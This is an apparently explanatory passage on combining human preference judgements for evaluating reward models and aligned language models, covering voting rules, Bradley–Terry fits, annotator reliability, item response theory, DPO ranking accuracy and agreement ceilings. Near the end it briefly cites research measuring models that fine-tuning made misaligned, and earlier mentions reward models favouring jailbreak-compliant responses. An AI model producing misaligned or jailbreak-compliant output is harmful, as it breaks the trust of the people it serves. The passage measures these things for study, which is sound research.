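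**Borda count** gives each response points for its position in each person's ranking. With three responses, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A gets 6 points from the three people who rank it first. B gets 3 points from those people and 4 from the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 2, so the reference ranking is B>A>C.

The methods differ because two people put A last, while nobody puts B last. Borda counts how far down people rank A, which pairwise majority ignores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey work that treats RLHF as a kind of voting. They describe Borda as favouring widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, and note the standard criticism that this rewards blandness.

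Now suppose one reward model ranks the responses A>B>C and another ranks them B>A>C. Their pairwise accuracy depends on the reference:

| Reference | Model ranking A>B>C | Model ranking B>A>C |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority or Kemeny | 100% | 67% |
| Borda | 67% | 100% |
| All 15 individual judgements | 73% | 67% |

The last row compares the reward model with each person on each pair, without using a consensus. The Kemeny order always does best on this test because it is chosen to have the fewest disagreements with those people, and so has the most agreements.

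The rankings can't show whether A or B is better for these five people. If three of them slightly prefer A and the other two greatly prefer B, choosing B would bring more satisfaction overall. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce identical comparison data even though different responses would maximise each population's total satisfaction. Choosing a method therefore involves a value judgement as well as statistics.

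### A Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda

Reward model training also combines people's judgements, usually without anyone choosing the method. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data and a model that can give each response its own score.

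Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, the win rate that the model predicts for a response, averaged over its opponents $z$, must equal its actual average win rate:

$$\operatorname{average}_z\ \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

Here the Borda count is the share of comparisons a response wins, which ranks responses in the same order as the points. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

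If every pair appears equally often in the five people's data, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that Bradley–Terry fits can contradict majority preferences in this way even when those preferences are consistent with one another and all pairs have the same number of comparisons.

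Developers may therefore train a reward model towards one consensus and test it against another. A reward model that learned these five people's votes perfectly through the Bradley–Terry loss would rank B>A>C and match 67% of their individual judgements, although 73% was possible. This mismatch could cause some of the apparent error on a ranking test, but only on prompts where people are fairly evenly divided.

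Taking a majority vote on each pair before training removes the mismatch in this example. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this, and the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Here, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. However, a 3–2 majority counts as much as a 5–0 one.

Borda also depends on which other responses are in the set. B owes its lead to its unanimous win over C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses being compared, A overtakes B. Adding three near-copies of A or B would be enough, because C would then be one response in six. A sampling accident could therefore change which answer the reward model prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone has to choose how to measure the similarity between responses.

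Another weakness is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three people who prefer A falsely report A>C>B, A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4. Contractors have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a product might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range indicates that people disagree, or that annotators followed different instructions. They tried this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected this conflict even though it was not labelled in the data, and penalising responses with uncertain scores made the reward model less likely to favour responses that comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

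The link with Borda can fail in a real reward model, because changing the score of one response changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. This happens when fitting other comparisons shifts the shared weights. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies how to guarantee agreement with unanimous preferences and with consistent majorities.

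### When no majority order exists

Majority preferences can form a cycle with as few as three people, even when each person's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks the responses A>B>C, another B>C>A and the third C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. No single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

Borda gives every response 3 points. Kemeny ties the three people's orders, since each has a total of 4 pairwise disagreements with the other two. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split on each is two to one.

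A reward model can match at most two of the three majorities, so its accuracy on this prompt can't exceed 67%. Testers can leave such prompts out or treat the responses as tied. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead breaks cycles by deleting some majority preferences, and proves that this procedure never deletes a preference everyone shares.

Another option is a *maximal lottery*, which gives each response a probability of being chosen instead of naming a single winner. The probabilities are set so that no rival choice would be preferred to the lottery on average. In the cycle, it chooses each response a third of the time, while in the earlier example with five people it always chooses A. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning from human feedback trains policies towards a maximal lottery by using predicted preferences between pairs of responses instead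 of scores. A maximal lottery is less useful for testing an ordinary reward model, which has to rank the responses.

### Scores from scattered comparisons

The consensus rules are simple to apply when everyone ranks the same responses, but often some people compare A with B while others compare B with C. Latent-ability models can combine these judgements by assuming that each response or system has a hidden score.

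The Bradley–Terry model is the usual choice. Thurstone's model, from 1927, is older and starts from how people make mistakes. A person perceives the quality of each response with some random error and chooses the one that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the chance of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

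where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the true qualities and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bradley–Terry follows from the same account with a different distribution of errors. The two models usually give similar results. If both predict a 71% win rate for a certain gap in quality, then at five times that gap Bradley–Terry gives the weaker response a 1.1% chance of winning and Thurstone gives it 0.3%.

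Chatbot Arena scores whole systems on a Bradley–Terry scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Frick and colleagues' best policy led the unmodified Llama model by 38 points, which corresponds to a win rate of only about 55%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the Bradley–Terry scores whose predictions are closest to them. "Closest" means the smallest average KL divergence between real and predicted preferences, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. More data brings the fit nearer to this best approximation but can't remove the approximation's own error. For the five people above, the prediction for every pair is wrong by about 18 percentage points, and it would still be wrong by that much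 after surveying a million people with the same mix of views.

The team checked this on artificial data. When preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted preferences from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they didn't, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6. The scores settled on the best approximation about equally well in both cases, so a developer who saw only that the scores had stabilised would not notice the larger prediction error.

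Pukdee and colleagues also state that the model is right if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources. It may fail if someone creates the rejected response by editing the preferred one, for instance by inserting an error. Independence is difficult to test with real text, but developers usually know how they made their pairs.

Even a correct model needs comparisons that link the right responses. The same team trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the one trained on HH-RLHF, although its score gaps between responses were smaller. The team attributes the higher accuracy to SHP's comparisons covering more of the differences that matter in the test data. This is plausible, but the study used only four datasets,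 and the test labels came from another reward model.

### Estimating the reliability of judges

The methods so far count every person's judgement equally. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their judgements accordingly. It gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, which records how often they report each label for each possible true label. For example, a strict annotator might often mark good answers as mediocre but rarely mark mediocre answers as good.

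Because the true labels are unknown, the method starts from majority votes. It estimates each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with those votes, then uses the matrices to revise the consensus labels. It repeats these two steps with the revised labels until the results converge.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time prefer B to A, and one who is right 90% of the time prefers A. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is better is

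$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=0.8$$

A majority vote would pick B, but Dawid–Skene, used to produce a single label, picks A. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probability and gives A a credit of 0.8, so an uncertain item affects the final scores less than a certain one.

They aim for a ranking of systems that changes little when some annotators drop out. On MT-Bench, where annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs of judgements, their method gave the most stable ranking and majority vote the least stable. On two datasets with higher agreement, all the methods were perfectly stable, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. On a small medical dataset, majority vote and Dawid–Skene were slightly more stable than their method. In simulations, Dawid–Skene recovered the true scores most accurately.

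Stability is a limited goal, since an alphabetical ranking would be perfectly stable. More seriously, these models treat disagreement as error. If a minority of annotators consistently want something different, the method may classify them as unreliable and reduce their influence. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could hide minority views. The approach is therefore better suited to checking facts than to judging matters of taste.

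Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add reliability to the Bradley–Terry model itself. The chance that judge $k$ prefers system $i$ to system $j$ becomes

$$\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

where $\gamma_k$ measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in quality. With a score gap of 1, a judge with $\gamma=2$ picks the better system 88% of the time, and one with $\gamma=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. In simulations, ignoring such differences biased the scores. Extra comparisons narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values, so the intervals contained the true scores less and less often.

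However, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive a judge is to differences on the scale that the judges jointly produce, not whether the judge is correct. If most judges prefer long answers, the scale will partly measure length, and a judge who ignores length will look unreliable.

A single judge's scores can't be checked against those of other judges. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 language models partly by reward-model scores. On everyday queries, where they had no reference answers, the rankings from their own reward model and a public one correlated at only 0.25. In three domains where they also used benchmark questions with known answers, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.99. Fitting a latent score didn't correct the reward model's errors, but the known answers limited how much those errors affected the ranking.

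### Weighting the test items

Test items differ in quality as much as judges do. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test taker together with the properties of each question. In its two-parameter form, the chance that reward model $m$ gets test item $i$ right is

$$P_{im} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the reward model's ability. The item's difficulty, $b_i$, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. Its discrimination, $a_i$, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. If every $a_i$ is 1, the formula becomes the Rasch model, which is a Bradley–Terry model of contests between reward models and items.

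The best estimate of ability makes the weighted number of correct answers equal to what the model predicts:

$$\sum_i a_i\,y_{im} = \sum_i a_i\,P_{im}$$

where $y_{im}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each item's weight is therefore its discrimination. Suppose a test has three items with a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. One reward model gets the first two right and another gets the last two right. Both have an accuracy of 67%, but their weighted totals are 3 and 1.5, and their estimated abilities are 1.35 and −0.19.

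Under this formula, difficulty doesn't affect the ranking of reward models scored on the same test. It does matter if they are scored on different tests or if the formula allows for guessing, as it should with pairs, where a model that chooses at random is right half the time.

Difficulty also helps in choosing items. An item's *Fisher information* measures how much it helps to pin down a test taker's ability:

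$$I = a_i^2\,P_{im}(1-P_{im})$$

An item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 provides information of 1 about a reward model with an ability of 0, but only 0.07 about one with an ability of 2, which would almost certainly get it right. A benchmark that separated weak reward models well may thus reveal little about strong ones.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a related argument about language-model judges. Pairs of responses that are far apart in the human ranking currently reveal more about a judge's quality than close pairs, so counting every pair equally can rank a worse judge above a better one. Close pairs should become more useful as judges improve.

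Has anyone applied this to reward models? Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, come closest. They fitted a four-parameter version to the answers of 114 models, including six reward models, on four preference benchmarks and three sets of factual questions. (Land also worked on RewardBench 2, one of the four.) The extra parameters are a floor $c_i$, for guessing, and a ceiling $d_i$, the chance that an extremely capable model would agree with the reference label:

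$$P_{im} = c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big)$$

To look for wrong labels, they fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. A better fit at 0 meant that more capable models were more likely to disagree with the label. This comparison flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. By GPT-5.4's assessment, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. The method flagged 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, but fewer than 1% of the reasoning items in the original RewardBench.

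An ordinary accuracy score gives these items full weight, so it penalises a reward model for being right when the label is wrong. A flag is a reason to check the label, but it doesn't prove the label is wrong, because strong models can make the same mistake and GPT-5.4 may make it too.

Land and Bikel's fit also gives each reward model an ability score, but a single number describes these models poorly. They did better on preference benchmarks and worse on factual questions than their overall ability suggests. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks.

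The study did not test whether reward models with higher ability scores train better policies, so it is still unclear whether weighting items would make a ranking test more useful to developers. Testing this would need many reward models. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 15, the share of correct flags among the top 100 fell from 98% to 85%, and with seven models it fell to 71%. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models might be enough, although many share a base model and so probably make similar mistakes.

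The best evidence that item weighting improves a test comes from ordinary language models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested successive training checkpoints of six other models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and chooses the remaining item with the most Fisher information.

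The validity check used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 items per benchmark, the method's average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing a small test set. With 143 items, its advantage over another method almost disappeared (8.6 places against 8.7), but its scores still fluctuated much less from one version of a model to the next. Item response theory accounted for the better predictions, while adaptive selection made the scores steadier.

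These tests had right answers, and the models ranged from nearly random to fairly capable. Competing reward models are usually closer in ability, and people may dispute the labels. Hofmann and colleagues also got worse results when they fitted one ability scale to all six benchmarks, which suggests that a reward model benchmark covering both safety and mathematics should have a separate scale for each.

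### How certain is the order?

A consensus order can look more certain than the votes justify. Five people choosing at random between A and B would always produce a majority of at least 3 to 2, so the vote for A over B in the first example is no evidence that most people prefer A. Even a unanimous vote like the one for B over C would happen by chance one time in 16. If the true split is 60–40, it takes about 100 people to be reasonably confident which option the majority prefers.

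The order may also change with the prompt. In *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) let each language model's latent score vary with the prompt. They then test whether one model ranks above another on every prompt in a subject area, not just on average.

Wang and colleagues' method produces a *confidence diagram*, which represents all the rankings that the data can't rule out. With 95% confidence, the true ranking is among them. An arrow joins two models only if the data establish their order. They applied it to language models answering medical questions, but a tester could draw a similar diagram for several responses to one prompt and score a reward model only on the pairs joined by arrows.

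Removing pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split would avoid penalising a reward model for disagreeing with labels decided largely by chance. But the remaining pairs would mostly be easy ones, which good reward models all tend to get right. Separating those models requires close pairs with reliable labels, and these need the most annotators.

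## Scoring an aligned model directly against human rankings

A tester can also check the trained policy directly against human rankings, without using the reward model. A language model assigns a probability to every response, including ones that people wrote, so the tester can rank any set of responses by their probabilities. If training has aligned the policy with human preferences, one might expect it to assign higher probabilities to the responses people ranked higher.

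Like other tests on fixed rankings, this one takes little compute, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything. Of the two main studies of it, both from 2024, one found that the test ranks chatbots in much the same order as human voters do, but the other found that preference training barely changes the result.

### From probabilities to a ranking

The tester starts with prompts that have several human-ranked answers. The model processes each answer one token at a time, and the tester records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The answer's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms:

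$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so a long answer tends to score badly even if each word is easy to predict. Testers often correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or characters. They then rank the answers by score and calculate accuracy or a correlation with the human ranking.

Suppose people rank three answers A>B>C, and B is mostly code, which has fewer characters per token:

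| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Log-likelihood | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 300 | −72 | −1.2 | −0.24 |
| B | 30 | 90 | −45 | −1.5 | −0.50 |
| C | 10 | 50 | −20 | −2.0 | −0.40 |

The total log-likelihood gives the order C>B>A, the reverse of the human ranking. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives A>B>C, which matches the human ranking, and dividing it by the number of characters gives A>C>B. Kendall's tau is −1, 1 and 0.33 respectively, although the model's predictions are the same in all three cases.

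None of the three is clearly right. The total reflects how likely the model is to write that exact answer, but it depends heavily on length. The normalised versions depend less on length, but they no longer describe how the model generates text. Dividing by characters lets testers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

### HumanRankEval

Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024), in *HumanRankEval*, took their rankings from Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, where people answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. They used 14 subject areas, such as physics, LaTeX and Python, and favoured topics on which they expected voters to agree. Each area has 500 questions with four answers each. Every question had at least 40 votes and every answer at least five, and the team discarded answers with tied votes. The 7,000 questions received over 700,000 votes.

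For each question, the team divides each answer's log-likelihood by the answer's length in characters and calculates the Pearson correlation between these scores and the votes. A model's final score is the average correlation across all questions.

Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, which matters here because each answer typically has about twice as many votes as the next. Suppose four answers have 80, 40, 20 and 10 votes, and a model's scores are evenly spaced. The correct order gives a correlation of 0.96. Swapping the bottom two answers lowers it to 0.88, while swapping the top two instead lowers it to 0.63. Spearman's rho would be 0.80 after either swap. A model's result on the benchmark therefore depends mostly on whether it favours the most popular answer.

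The scores matched expectations in several checks. They rose with size across seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and across four StarCoderBase models. Instruction tuning usually raised scores too. Llama 2 Chat 7B, for instance, scored higher than Llama 2 13B, which was not instruction-tuned, while a leaderboard based mainly on knowledge tests ranked the larger model higher. Among instruction-tuned models, the scores correlated at 0.96 with Chatbot Arena ratings, compared with 0.92 for MT-Bench, which used GPT-4 as a judge, and 0.85 for the knowledge leaderboard.

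The 0.96 is impressive, but it comes from a small group of open models with at most 16 billion parameters. It is also not a fully independent check, because Gritta and colleagues chose Pearson correlation partly because of this agreement with Chatbot Arena. With Spearman correlation, the figure would have been 0.85.

Another concern is that language models often train on text from these websites. The team argues that such training would have inflated some models' scores and spoiled the agreement with Chatbot Arena, unless all the models had benefited about equally. The method also needs token probabilities, so the team had to leave out proprietary models. They recommend the benchmark for quick checks during development, not as a replacement for human judgement.

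### Low accuracy after preference training

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether RLHF and DPO teach a policy to order responses as people do. They count a pair as correct if

$$\pi(y^+\mid x)\ \ge\ \pi(y^-\mid x)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The policy's *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs it gets right. If a prompt has more than two responses, the whole order has to match, so random ordering of four responses would succeed only one time in 24.

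These are some of their results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four people judged each pair:

| Model | Accuracy, total log-likelihood | Accuracy, per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B, before DPO | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 42.1% | 54.3% |

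Accuracy on total log-likelihood is below 50%, probably because people often prefer the longer response. DPO changed the accuracy of Tulu and Zephyr by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Llama 2 Chat did no better on this measure than GPT-2, a 2019 model that works very poorly as an assistant, so the measure is weak evidence of how good a model is.

HumanRankEval's larger sample and more sensitive measure may partly explain why it separated models so much better. Chen and colleagues also tested models on Stack Exchange answers, but they used 1,000 questions and counted a ranking as correct only if the whole order matched. Per-token accuracy ranged from 28% to 33%, with a margin of error of nearly three points, so real differences between models would have been hard to detect.

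### How far from the ideal?

Perfect accuracy isn't a fair target, because RLHF and DPO both keep the policy close to its reference model. Chen and colleagues worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y^+$, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

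Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected one −100, and three quarters of people prefer the first. With $\beta$ at 0.1, perfect training multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, but the rejected response remains about 8,000 times as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is $3^{20}$, and the preferred response becomes about seven times as probable.

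The team calculated this ideal for four models, using five values of $\beta$ because they didn't know which one every developer had used. Actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal.

The upper end of that range looks doubtful. At the largest $\beta$ they tried, 10, even a unanimous vote (which they treated as odds of about 1,000 to 1) only doubles the ratio. This should correct few of the pairs that a reference model gets wrong on total log-likelihood. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy reported for Zephyr is 90%, while its reference model scored 41.5%. An error in this calculation would change the size of the gap between ideal and observed accuracy, but it wouldn't affect the low observed accuracies.

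### Why DPO seldom reverses a wrong order

DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which response is now more probable. For the same pair, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69, as it does for every pair. If training raises the preferred response's log-probability from −120 to −115 and lowers the rejected one's from −100 to −105, the loss falls to 0.31. DPO's implicit reward, which compares each probability with the reference model's, now ranks the pair correctly. But the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, so its ranking accuracy on the pair is zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses preference accuracy as measured by the implicit reward.

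Chen and colleagues proved exactly how low the loss has to go. If $c$ is the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one, the policy orders the pair correctly if and only if

$$\text{loss}\le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Here $c$ is 20, so the loss must fall to 0.13. If $c$ were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007. A pair's weight in the update also shrinks as its loss falls, from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the loss reaches 0.13.

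In one set of experiments, DPO rarely corrected pairs that the model had ordered wrongly. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preferences, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss, after which the model began to overfit.

Later work has found related weaknesses in DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that training can minimize the DPO loss by lowering the probability of the rejected response without raising that of the preferred one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses in which DPO reverses a correct order and lowers the average reward. When each pair is compared equally often, DPO raises the average reward instead.

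Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) responded with *FocalPO*, a method that reduces the weight of pairs the policy ranks wrongly and concentrates on those it already ranks correctly. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, was 49.8%, compared with 47.5% for DPO. After correction for length, the rates were 54.7% and 48.2%. Giving wrongly ranked pairs more weight produced worse results than ordinary DPO. However, the method uses the implicit reward to determine which pairs are ranked wrongly, so the results don't directly show what happens to ranking accuracy as Chen and colleagues define it.

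### When accuracy and win rate diverge

Chen and colleagues also tracked the win rate of Pythia 2.8B against its reference model during DPO, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

They then varied how strongly the reference model influenced the loss. When its influence was at least 1.25 times the normal level, accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With less influence, the policy's weights moved further from their starting point and the two no longer did so. The team suspects that pushing the two responses further apart eventually damages the writing ability the model learned in pretraining. This is plausible, but the evidence on win rates comes from one small model and one dataset.

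Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in larger models (7 and 35 billion parameters) trained with DPO and two related methods. Neither a higher likelihood for preferred responses nor a wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved the models' output. Very wide gaps often went with worse results, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO. Higher likelihood did tend to help the models recall facts, while slightly lower likelihood made responses more varied. A reward model judged the output, so these results don't directly show what people would have preferred.

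### What the probabilities can and can't show

Like any test on fixed responses, this one doesn't measure what the policy usually writes. Suppose people prefer response A to B and B to C, and a policy writes A 2% of the time, B 1% and C 97%. Its ranking accuracy on the pair A and B is 100%, but nearly every user gets C, the worst of the three.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), who had both worked on the 2024 study with Chen, turned this objection into a theorem in *Preference learning made easy*. They require a measure of a policy to increase with the chance that people prefer its response, and to weight each response by how often the policy writes it. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, apart from variants that first rescale the preference probabilities. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition. The result depends on accepting both conditions, and a tester who cares most about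 rare but terrible responses might reject the second.

Probability is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that human writing is not the text to which a model assigns the highest probability, and that quality drops when likelihood is very high or very low. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that less predictable human creative writing received slightly higher quality scores from a reward model, with an average correlation of 0.07. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) concludes from tests on mathematics and common-sense questions that using probability to filter out bad answers works better than maximising it.

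Likelihood and human rankings may also agree partly because both tend to be higher for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that people consistently favour typical text in human preference data, and language models also assign high probability to such text.

Still, the probabilities contain some information about which response is better. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward model. When Zhou and Li tested this on their benchmark of response styles, scores derived from the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ordered 61.3% of pairs correctly. That was slightly better than the same model's written rankings but well below the best trained reward model. The labels came from language models, so this isn't a direct test of agreement with people.

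The method is probably most useful for measuring how training changes a model's ranking of fixed responses. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses it to study models that fine-tuning has made misaligned. For each prompt, the researchers subtract the per-token log-likelihood of an aligned response from that of a misaligned one, then subtract the same difference for the original model. The second subtraction removes any advantage one response had before fine-tuning, for example because its wording was more predictable. The researchers state that this measure does not directly estimate how often a model produces misaligned text, so they also sample responses from each model and have a language model judge them.

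## Whose rankings count, and how much agreement is possible

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model can't match all of them, so part of its shortfall on a ranking test is unavoidable. The *agreement ceiling*, the highest ranking accuracy possible with a given set of labels, depends on how divided people are, how many of them judged each pair, and who they were.

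### The arithmetic of the ceiling

Suppose 80% of people prefer the same response in every test pair, and each label comes from one randomly chosen person. The label matches the majority view 80% of the time, so a reward model that always matches the majority scores 80%, and no other model can expect to do better. A reward model that matches the majority 90% of the time earns a point when it and the label both match the majority, and also when they both depart from it:

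$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

In general, if the label matches the majority with probability $q$ and the reward model does so with probability $a$, the expected accuracy is

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

Disagreement also makes reward models harder to tell apart. Raising $a$ by 10 percentage points raises measured accuracy by 6 points when $q$ is 0.8, but by only 2 points when $q$ is 0.6.

The formula assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to how divided people are. Suppose people are unanimous on half the pairs and split 60–40 on the rest, so that $q$ still averages 0.8. A reward model that matches the majority on 90% of pairs scores 78% if all its errors fall on the divided pairs, but 70% if they all fall on the unanimous ones.

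Taking a majority vote of several people raises the ceiling, because the label is more likely to match the view of the wider population. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, therefore insists on separating tests against one random annotator from tests against a majority vote. The table gives the ceiling for each kind of label:

| Split in the population | One person | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
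|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The rate at which annotators agree with one another is usually lower than the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting their choices, though testers often treat it as the ceiling. With an 80–20 split, two random people agree only 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), but a model that always picks the majority's choice matches 80% of people. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward model matched their choices 72.4% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same split, 73% agreement would imply a ceiling of 84%, so the reward model may have had room to improve by as much as 11 points. The ceiling would be as low as 73% only if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on all the others.

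### Estimating the ceiling from a few raters

Testers rarely know the true split, and it is difficult to estimate from a few votes. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators. Five designers judged each pair on criteria such as typography or colour harmony. For each pair, the team divided the larger number of votes by five, and the results averaged 0.741. They call this average a leave-one-out ceiling, meaning how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. Their best model matched the five-designer majority on 61.1% of pairs, which they describe as 13 points below the ceiling.

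However, the calculation compares each designer with a majority that includes their own vote, so a 3–2 vote counts as three designers matching the majority. Five people choosing at random would score 0.69 on average.

The votes split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, which is enough to do the calculation properly. After a 5–0 vote, every designer agrees with the other four. After a 4–1 vote, four of the five do. After a 3–2 vote, each designer on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie among the others, worth half a point, and each designer on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other design. The average is

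$$0.173\times1+0.361\times0.8+0.466\times0.3=0.60$$

Random choices would give 0.50 by this method. If the five designers are typical, a sixth would match their majority on about 61–62% of pairs, so the best model already matched the majority about as well as another designer would.

That figure still isn't a ceiling, because a model that always matched the panel's majority would score 100%. How close a model could get depends on how much of each vote was due to chance, and five votes per pair are too few to determine that. The model was right on only 65.3% of the pairs on which all five designers agreed, so it clearly had room to improve.

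Inoshita measured how much estimates of this ceiling can vary, using texts that people had labelled with emotions. With about 3.4 annotators per text, different statistical methods estimated the lowest possible error rate at between 26% and 39%. A public classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which is 13 points above the lowest estimate and about equal to the highest. Small panels tend to show more agreement than the population they are drawn from, so the simplest estimate makes the ceiling too high. One precaution is to estimate the ceiling from some of the annotators and score the model against the others.

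### Experts against crowdworkers

A ceiling on agreement applies only to the annotator pool that supplied the labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice of pool matters. The test used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale that allowed ties.

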